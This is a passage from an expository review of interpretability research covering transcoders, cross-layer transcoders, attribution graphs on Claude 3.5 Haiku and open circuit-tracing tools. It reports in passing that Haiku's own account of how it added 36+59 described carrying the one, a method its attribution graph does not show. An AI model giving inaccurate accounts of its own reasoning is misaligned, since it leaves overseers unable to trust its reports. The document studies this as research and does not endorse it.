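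The method did not explain attention patterns. In the greater-than task, it showed that a head passed on the start year but not why the head attended to that year. In longer reasoning, where the heads attend may be most of what a researcher wants to know. The paper suggested extending transcoders to approximate the computation of attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, still freezes attention for each prompt, so only the connections through MLP layers are independent of the input.

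Reconstruction error is the second problem. In the 2024 experiments, transcoders were about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, and whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce is missing from the circuit. These errors can add up along a path through several layers. Larger dictionaries should reduce the error, but the size needed may be impractical. Features that each cover a range of years resemble entries in a lookup table, and a 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the same pattern for addition. Such a table is accurate in a sense but misses the structure of the computation. According to the update, capturing everything a model computes this way would probably take an astronomical number of features, with many more parameters than the model itself.

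The remaining problem is that each transcoder imitates only one layer. If a model builds up the same feature over five consecutive layers, five transcoders may each learn a version of it, and the circuit shows a chain of near-copies instead of one step. In GPT-2 small, such a chain can have at most twelve links. Commercial models have many more layers, so the same design would produce longer paths and give the greedy search more chances to drop something important.

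## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025

Anthropic published a way to shorten such chains about four months after the transcoder paper. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) described sparse networks whose features can span many layers of a model. Five months later, Anthropic combined one variant of this design with the transcoder paper's attribution method and applied the result to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

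### Why one transcoder per layer was not enough

The 2024 note illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. Two features are present in the residual stream across five consecutive layers, and MLP layers partway through combine them into a third, which persists through the fifth layer. Separate SAEs at each layer would learn 13 features, ten for the original two and three for the new one, while an ideal description would need only three in total.

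Ameisen and colleagues later offered a reason real models produce such copies. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and each layer divides its input by that length before using it. Information written early therefore fades unless later layers write it again.

A crosscoder has one set of feature activations for many layers and a separate decoder for each layer. Two layers share a feature if it fires on the same inputs in both, even if its direction differs. The dictionary that Yun and colleagues fitted to BERT in 2021 required a feature's direction to be the same in every layer. That seems too strict, since the crosscoder's features changed direction substantially from layer to layer.

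The team trained one crosscoder on all residual stream layers of an 18-layer research model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Its clearest advantage was describing all the layers at once, because the SAEs needed a separate copy of a persistent feature at every layer.

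A crosscoder that reads from every layer is awkward for tracing circuits, because a feature may depend on layers that come after the ones it writes to. The team therefore also tried a causal version, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In their October 2024 note, the team reported only preliminary experiments with CLTs and warned that this kind of causal description probably differs from the underlying model's own causal structure.

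### The cross-layer transcoder and its loss

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the CLT reads at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the output of the real MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compute

$$f^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} f^k$$

JumpReLU applies a threshold to each feature, as the encoder of a Gated SAE in effect does. To rebuild the output of layer 5, the CLT adds up the active features of layers 1 to 5, each of which has its own decoder vector for layer 5. Training minimises

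$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh(c\,\|d_i^\ell\|\,f_i^\ell)$$

where $d_i^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant.

The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty roughly counts active features. If the quantity inside the brackets rises from 3 to 6, the penalty rises from 0.995 to just under 1, whereas an L1 penalty would double. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so training still pushes weak features towards zero. A tanh penalty had made Claude 3 Sonnet's features less interpretable. For CLTs, combining it with JumpReLU gave a modestly better trade-off between error and sparsity than the alternatives, although Ameisen and colleagues suspect other choices would do about as well.

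This design requires many decoder vectors. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its lowest layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in the first of these needs 17 decoder vectors and a feature in the last needs one, for an average of nine if the layers have equally many features. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

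The table shows the range of dictionary sizes, and the results of the largest run on each model.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and more of them active per token, yet nearly twice the error. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that larger models need more features to reach the same error. Haiku's 30 million features also had to cover every MLP layer. The Haiku CLT was trained partly on fine-tuning data, unlike the Sonnet dictionaries.

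### From a replacement model to a graph

Researchers can run the language model with a trained CLT's reconstructions in place of all MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. Errors accumulate because later layers read a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used random passages from public text and, to exclude trivial predictions, counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

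A model that agrees half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model:

1. It adds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction back in, as a fixed vector for each token and layer. These vectors are the error nodes.
2. It copies the attention patterns and the normalisation factors from the original model's run on the prompt and holds them constant.

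The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This would be true even with a useless CLT, so the match doesn't show how good the explanation is. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and may be poor elsewhere.

After these steps, the only nonlinear operations left are the thresholds of the features. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is therefore its activation times a fixed weight:

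$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^k)^\top J_k\, e_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, $d_s^k$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $k$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_k$ covers every route from layer $k$ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

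The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has weight $A_{s \to t}$.

The 2025 method keeps the linear attribution and frozen attention patterns from 2024 and adds error nodes, which represent what the CLT fails to reproduce. The earlier method left this out. Error nodes can't be interpreted and have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there.

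### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Unlike the greedy search of 2024, the 2025 method adds up all paths before it discards anything. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

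The term $A^2$ covers paths with two steps, $A^3$ those with three, and so on.

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 20% directly from the token "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature gets 75% of its input from "Dallas" and 25% from another error node. The total influence of "Dallas" on the output is then $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.65$, and the combined influence of the two error nodes is $0.35$.

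By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This cuts the nodes about 10-fold and the edges about 500-fold, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%.

The same arithmetic measures how much the error nodes hide. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes back to the prompt's tokens, 0.65 in the example. The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the share of non-error input over all nodes, weighted by their influence, which gives $(0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.75)/1.6 \approx 0.78$. On a representative prompt, with 10 million features for the 18-layer model, the scores were:

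| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer transcoder's graph, error nodes supplied about 20% of the input to the important nodes, but about 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, 63% of the influence on the output started there.

Path length probably explains most of the gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the input survives each CLT step and 78% survives each per-layer step, the share that survives the whole path is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer version. Both are close to the measured scores, but the calculation is rough and combines numbers from different prompts.

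For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT's graph did not. If the original model works that way too, the CLT's graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one group because only the initial D matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method covered the range of groupings they needed.

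### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, opens with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the whole association, or it could work out Texas first. Templeton and colleagues had switched features off one at a time on a similar question about Kobe Bryant and found a California feature. The attribution graph also shows how the features connect.

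One path in the graph runs from the word "capital" to a group of features that promote naming a capital. Another runs from "Dallas" to a group of Texas features. Both groups feed features that promote the word "Austin", and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly. The graph also has a direct path from the Dallas features to the Austin ones. Haiku therefore seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised association at the same time.

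The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. They set each group of features in turn to a negative multiple of its normal activation.

- With the Dallas group inhibited, the Texas and Austin groups weakened, while the group that promotes naming a capital hardly changed. Haiku answered with other state capitals.
- With the "capital" group inhibited, the features that promote naming a capital weakened, and so did the Austin group. The Texas group hardly changed.
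- With the features that promote naming a capital inhibited directly, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. It then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but needed stronger activations, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

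### What the interventions can confirm

These tests are less independent of the graph than they look. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and a change at layer 2 may already alter what the model computes at layer 3, so adding the feature's effect at both layers could count it twice. The team therefore calculates the changed MLP outputs once, up to a chosen layer, and holds them fixed while the rest of the model runs. As a result, direct effects on features up to that layer match the graph almost automatically, and the later, indirect effects and the final answer are the informative results. In the Dallas test, the change of answer is much better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

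Researchers also have some choice in the intervention settings. Ameisen and colleagues usually report results for the intervention layer with the largest effect, and they often need to push features to several times their normal strength or well below zero. They suspect this is because features capture only part of a mechanism, so a small change to them doesn't outweigh the rest.

They also ran more systematic checks on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another check, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the agreement worsened considerably over further layers. Larger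 dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on direction, so a lower error doesn't guarantee that the CLT computes things the way the model does.

### Rhymes and sums

In some of the case studies, the team found mechanisms it hadn't expected. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku planned its rhymes in these cases, but the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated.

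For "36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit through a feature that detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the output changed to 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 was the school method of carrying the one, which the graph doesn't show.

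The digit-pair features resemble the lookup tables of the earlier greater-than study, and there is a mathematical reason for them. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of one term for each operand. Call these terms $g(a)$ and $h(b)$. Then

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two operands, so the model needs an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs.

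The fixed weights from the 2024 method still help here. Ameisen and colleagues computed them for the features active on addition problems and found that most connections made sense. Across the whole dictionary, many large weights connect features that never fire together, so they have no effect on real text. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together filters out many of these weights, but the result depends heavily on those coactivation statistics and hides cases where one feature suppresses another.

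### Prompts where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. All the published examples come from that quarter. Even in these cases, they say they explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they caution that an audit using this method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety.

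Attribution graphs often fail because they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain how they arise. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", models continue with "Sally" because an attention head looks for what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not why the model looked there. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows how Haiku copies the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as the right date.

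Error nodes can also hide the computation a graph is meant to show. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

A graph also contains only active features, so it can miss an explanation that depends on an inactive one. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact, a researcher has to know what suppressed the default features. The team worked around this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the fictional "Michael Batkin".

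Feature splitting is a problem for CLTs too. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. Features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. Researchers can group related features by hand, but this takes effort and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained user can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further validation.

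### Circuit tracing on open models

On 29 May 2025, 63 days after the two papers, Anthropic released a free library, *circuit-tracer*, that let outside researchers use the method. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme built the library, and its first examples were Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The Gemma graphs use transcoders that Google had already trained. Each of these transcoders imitates a single layer, so the first public version for Gemma lacked the cross-layer features that had shortened Anthropic's graphs.

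Most later work outside Anthropic has made the same compromise. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied per-layer transcoders to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images and text, and human experts still worked out the final circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) took up a question the poetry study had left open and traced Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory, and each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two to compute. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training the cross-layer transcoders that these studies lacked.

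*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features. It first keeps only the most influential ones, typically reducing 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700, and then sorts them into groups by concept. To test a group, it compares the effect of changing those features with the effect of changing the same number of random features from the same layers. This control is useful because changing any large set of features strongly enough will probably change a model's output.

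*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features. It reports useful results, but tested only one model on 15 reference graphs. Its grouping method ignores each feature's layer and token position and the connections between features, which human analysts rely on.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and, without anyone having to read the graphs, looks for structural patterns that separate faulty steps from sound ones. This could be useful even when no one can explain the individual features. However, the patterns are statistical signs of an error, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't observe the underlying circuits directly.

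### Replacing the attention layers

Explaining an attention pattern is harder than explaining an MLP output because it depends on pairs of features, one on the attending token and one on the token it attends to. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest Haiku run, two tokens have up to about 55,000 such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that a sparse replacement for the attention layers might make the problem manageable, and called this one of the most important future directions.

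*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a replacement for attention layers, called Lorsa. It has many small heads, of which few are active at a time, and each moves information along a single direction, using one vector to read and one to write. The part that computes where a head attends can't be simplified as much, because performance dropped sharply when the researchers gave it fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Groups of Lorsa heads therefore share it. If $n$ is the width of the residual stream and a group has as many heads as the shared part has dimensions, each head has $2n$ parameters for its two vectors and $2n$ for its portion of the shared part, or $4n$ in total.

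This makes it easier to interpret what a head moves. Explaining why it attends to a particular token remains closer to the original problem, because a group of Lorsa heads is almost the same as one ordinary head apart from the sparsity.

Lorsa also had a substantial share of dead units, as early SAEs did. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this to random starting weights, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available dimensions. Initializing each group of Lorsa heads in the subspace used by the corresponding original head sharply reduced the number of dead parameters.

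### Does the replacement behave like the model?

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish between reconstruction, which measures how closely a transcoder matches the MLP output, and replacement, which measures how well the whole model works with transcoders in place of its MLPs. They count Anthropic's replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. The graph behind that score includes error nodes that correct for what the transcoders miss, so a high score doesn't show that the features could produce the answer without this correction.

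Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluate a replacement model by comparing its next-token predictions with the original model's. Anthropic's most relevant number by that standard is the 50% agreement on the 18-layer model. *DifFRACT* applies a similarly strict test to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. It replaces all 32 MLP layers with transcoders at once, adds no error terms, and compares the generated images with the original model's on 512 prompts.

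The comparison with neurons is also less settled than it seemed in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons, but their baseline set weakly active neurons to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the strongest neurons and train a small linear correction to make up for the missing ones, in some versions with an extra connection from the layer's input. Anthropic's baseline had no such correction, so it may have understated how well neurons can perform. Ameisen and colleagues also expected graphs built from raw neurons to yield plenty of interesting insights, and such graphs would not require training a CLT.

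## What was kept, retuned and replaced between small and large models

Anthropic changed the transcoder more in scaling it to Claude 3.5 Haiku than it changed the sparse autoencoder in scaling it to Claude 3 Sonnet. Measuring how much more requires a rule for when two versions of a part count as the same part.

Two versions have the same form if, with suitable numbers, they can compute the same things. For example, the 2023 autoencoder subtracted the bias $b_d$ from its input and the April 2024 version did not. But

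$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$$

so the later version can match the earlier one by learning a different $b_e$, and the form is the same. Settings are the numbers a researcher chooses, such as coefficients, starting values and schedules. Each part then has one of four fates:

- **Kept**: the form and the settings are the same.
- **Retuned**: the form is the same and the settings are new.
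- **Replaced**: a part with a different form does the same job.
- **Added**: the part does a job that nothing did at toy scale.

The table compares only the start and end of each path. For SAEs, it compares the one-layer model of October 2023 with Claude 3 Sonnet, and for transcoders, the GPT-2-size models of 2024 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table lists changes to starting values under dead features because the main reason for them was to prevent dead features.

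| Component | SAE path | Transcoder path |
|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Kept: the decoder still adds up directions | Kept: the same, with one direction per layer written to |
| Encoder and decoder | Kept: one encoding step, linear decoder | Kept: the same |
| Activation function | Kept: ReLU | Replaced: JumpReLU leaves strong activations unshrunk |
| Sparsity penalty | Retuned: still L1, now scaled by the length of the direction | Replaced: tanh roughly counts active features |
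| Dead features | Replaced: new starting values and a gradual penalty made resampling unnecessary | Probably replaced: Anthropic's recipe had a new loss for silent features |
| Site in the model | Replaced: the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer and collects features spread over layers | Replaced: features write to all later MLP outputs, which shortens paths |
| Scaling laws | Added: large runs cost too much to repeat | Added: Anthropic's recipe used them to set training length and learning rate |
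| Interpretability scoring | Retuned for random features (stronger judge), replaced for hand-picked ones | Added: scores for whole graphs |
| Attribution formula | Kept: activation times effect per unit | Kept: the same, summed over the layers written to |
| Attention | Kept: features still leave it unexplained | Kept: patterns still frozen |

Five of the ten parts survived unchanged on the SAE path and four on the transcoder path.

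### The parts that stayed

The encoder–decoder form is the most certain entry in the table. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) sorts SAE variants by whether they keep features sparse with a penalty, a fixed limit or an information bottleneck. All have an encoder that produces a few active features and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those features.

The attribution formula looks different at each scale but is the same underneath. In March 2024 Anthropic scored the features of an 18-layer model by

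$$\text{attr}_i = f_i \, (d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{D})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the gap between the scores of two possible next tokens, and the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{D}$ measures how that gap responds to small changes in the residual stream. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with basketball compared to golf, the top feature fired on words such as "layup" and "point guard". In a one-layer model, the gradient at the MLP activations is a fixed vector made from the output weights, apart from a rescaling. The formula then reduces to the calculation of 2023, which multiplied a feature's direction by those weights. In deeper models the gradient depends on the prompt, so the score is only an approximation.

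Transcoders remove most of that dependence by freezing the remaining nonlinearities. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still does this. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a procedure that does the same and also includes error corrections.

The error corrections count as additions on the transcoder path, but they came from work on SAEs in small models. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and others, had already given each autoencoder's error its own node in a six-layer Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Anthropic pointed out in April 2024 that this approach has a weakness, because an autoencoder with no features would also give a sparse circuit, made up entirely of error nodes.

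The assumption that each feature is a single direction was also kept without being confirmed, and results from larger models have cast doubt on it. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in two dimensions. Moving a point around the circle changed the model's answer to questions like "two days from Monday" according to the angle, regardless of the distance from the centre. The paper found few other features of this kind, and Anthropic noted that this could mean either that such features are rare or that the SAE-based search misses them. Work on small models had already given reason to doubt the assumption. In a one-layer model that Anthropic had altered to make its neurons very sparse, one neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". The neuron's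 meaning depended on how strongly it fired, which a method that looks only for directions would miss.

The table lists attention as kept only because nobody had a working replacement. By January 2024, Anthropic was experimenting with a sparse attention block that would predict an attention layer's output from its input, but described the work as very early.

### The penalty that came back

The tanh penalty is hard to classify because Anthropic rejected it and later made it standard. In February 2024, Anthropic tested a penalty of the form

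$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f)$$

Because the tanh penalty levels off at $A/B$, it puts almost no pressure on clearly active features to shrink. The tanh autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss at the same number of active features, often much more.

Features trained with a tanh penalty were much harder to interpret than those trained with L1. Many more of them fired often, and the most frequent fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team suspected that L1 helps because it also penalises strong activations. Under the simplest version of that theory, a strong enough tanh penalty should have removed the frequent features, but it did not. The team varied both constants in the penalty over a wide range, then put the method aside. Three months later, Templeton and colleagues still could not explain the problem.

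In June 2024, Anthropic tested TopK and Gated SAEs and found frequent features there too, but they caused no trouble at a low L0. This suggested that frequent features were a common result of removing shrinkage rather than a specific fault of tanh. Anthropic concluded that its tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large dictionaries with few active features. It inferred this from the TopK and Gated results and did not report a new tanh run.

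If the SAE path ends with Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 was retuned, and tanh was a failed experiment that the table doesn't show. If it ends eight months later, in January 2025, tanh replaced L1, because by then Anthropic's published recipe used a tanh penalty.

### The January 2025 recipe

The recipe covers both methods, because the target $y$ doesn't have to equal the input $x$. For an SAE the two are the same, and for a transcoder $y$ is the MLP output. With $z$ for the encoder's values before the threshold, $\theta_i$ for the threshold of feature $i$, and $d_i$ for its direction, Anthropic computes

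$$z = W_e x + b_e, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh(c\, f_i \|d_i\|) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|d_i\|$$

The rule for $f_i$ is JumpReLU. If other features regularly add interference of 0.3 to a feature's encoder value, a ReLU encoder can remove it with a bias of −0.3, but this also reduces a true value of 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 sets the interference to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged. Anthropic had already suggested in March 2024, in a comment on a theoretical paper about how networks compute with overlapping features, that dictionary learning might benefit from a threshold that rounds interference to zero.

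The threshold is hard to train. A small change to $\theta_i$ has no effect unless some $z_i$ lies between the old and new thresholds, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. Following a Google DeepMind paper by Rajamanoharan and others, Anthropic uses a substitute slope for values within 1 of the threshold. The thresholds start at about 1.1, so this range initially runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. DeepMind used the substitute slope only to train the thresholds, while Anthropic lets it influence all the weights. Decode Research, which maintains an open library for training SAEs, calls JumpReLU state of the art and possibly better than the batch version of TopK, but harder to train.

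The tanh term has $c = 4$ and a default $\lambda_S$ of 20, although the same note also mentions values around 10. Anthropic scaled activations in the same way in April 2024, so the new penalty can be compared with the old L1 penalty at its default strength of 5:

| Activation | L1 penalty | Tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |

The new penalty is therefore much harsher on weak activations and more lenient on strong ones.

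The last term, the pre-act loss, targets dead features. When a feature is silent, the term pushes its encoder value up toward the threshold, so even a feature that never fires gets a training signal. (The formula above uses $z_i$ where Anthropic's note prints $f_i$, because $f_i$ is zero for a silent feature and would give its encoder no signal.) The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because features are silent almost all the time. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens gets about 100,000 pushes per firing, with a combined weight of about 0.3. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful.

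Most of the remaining changes concern how training starts and how fast it runs:

| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty reaches full strength | after 5% of training | at the end of training |
| Features active on each input at the start | about half of the dictionary | about 10,000 |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |

The squared error, the linear decoder, the optimiser and the input scaling are the same as in April 2024. Anthropic says it hadn't extensively tested which of its choices mattered, so it is unclear from the recipe whether tanh worked this time because of JumpReLU, the larger dictionaries, or something else. Two months later, Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoders with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty.

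### Which changes did scale force?

A change that also improves a small model wasn't forced by scale, even if researchers discovered it while working on a large one. By this test, the fixes for shrinkage could have been adopted early. DeepMind's Gated SAEs beat standard ones on a one-layer model, and TopK beat ReLU on GPT-2 small. TopK became more valuable at scale, but the idea dates from 2013, four years before the transformer.

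Dead features are a mixed case, because "scale" can refer to the size of the language model or the size of the dictionary. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that the share of dead features rises with dictionary size and can easily exceed 50% in very large dictionaries, even with resampling. OpenAI found many dead features even on GPT-2 small when it left out its countermeasures. A small model with an oversized dictionary therefore shows most of the problem with much less compute, but not all of it, since Anthropic's April 2024 recipe nearly eliminated dead features on smaller transformers but not on Sonnet.

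The starting values are another effect of dictionary size, and a rough calculation shows why. In the April 2024 recipe, the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, with random directions of length about 0.1 and no bias. About half of the $m$ features then fire on any input $x$ with $n$ entries, and together they return roughly

$$0.005 \, \frac{m}{n} \, x$$

With 131,072 features for 512 neurons, an SAE's starting reconstruction is about 1.3 times its input, a reasonable place to start. With 34 million features and an assumed width of 10,000, it would be about 17 times the input, and training would begin with an enormous error. Anthropic had seen the starting error grow with the number of features, $m$, and warned that this might cause problems for large enough dictionaries. The January 2025 recipe cancels the growth by multiplying the starting encoder by $n/m$, where $n$ is the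 input width. This helps a small dictionary little, so the change was close to being required by scale.

The change of site depends on the model's depth. A one-layer model cannot spread a feature over several MLP layers, so it gives no reason to move to the residual stream or to let features write to many layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that the spreading might begin in fairly small models and get worse with size, since little in training would favor putting a feature in GPT-2's 17th MLP layer over its 18th. Cunningham and colleagues had already reported training SAEs on the residual stream of small multi-layer models in September 2023. If the comparison started with that work, the table would list the site as kept.

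The 2023 test for hand-picked features doesn't work for the abstract features found in large models, such as errors in code, so Templeton and colleagues replaced it with ratings by Claude 3 Opus. For randomly chosen features, they still had a language model predict activations from an explanation of the feature. A stricter check would replace a layer's activations with such predictions and measure how well the model still performs. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens. At the same prices, 34 million features would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million per passage.

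The changes most clearly forced by scale are those that save money or make a large run possible. They include scaling laws and the software that split dictionaries over many chips. That software isn't in the table, and a 4,096-feature dictionary doesn't need it.

Results on small models also made some methods look better than they later proved and others look worse. Ghost gradients helped one-layer models but did little for larger ones. Tanh looked bad in early 2024 and was standard a year later, but Anthropic didn't publish the sizes of the models and dictionaries behind the early result, so size may not explain the change.

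### How much the count is worth

There is a good case that the idea transferred nearly whole. The Sonnet paper adds nothing to the 2023 equations except a factor for the length of each direction. The attribution arithmetic of the Haiku graphs is close to that of the GPT-2 paper. Even where the table lists a part as replaced, the new part does the same job.

Most of the published effort went into parts that the first small-model papers had not settled, and much of the final quality came from them. Applying the 2023 setup to Sonnet unchanged would probably have given a much worse result. But not all of these parts needed a large model to settle. The fixes for shrinkage and much of the work on dead features needed only a small model and a large dictionary. Cross-layer writing needed a deeper model, but Ameisen and colleagues developed it on one with 18 layers. Only the remaining dead features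 in Sonnet, the engineering, and the scoring of abstract features seem to have had to wait for production models.

The count of four or five kept parts out of ten is much weaker evidence than either of these arguments, because some parts matter more than others. Anthropic believed that including the length of the directions in the penalty was its most important change before Sonnet, but the table lists it as a retuning. The unsolved problem of attention counts as one kept part, the same as the encoder and decoder that make the method work.

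The number of rows in this table is arbitrary too. In OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, TopK replaces both the activation function and the penalty, so those two replaced parts could share one row. If every setting of the January 2025 recipe had its own row, retuned parts would outnumber all others.

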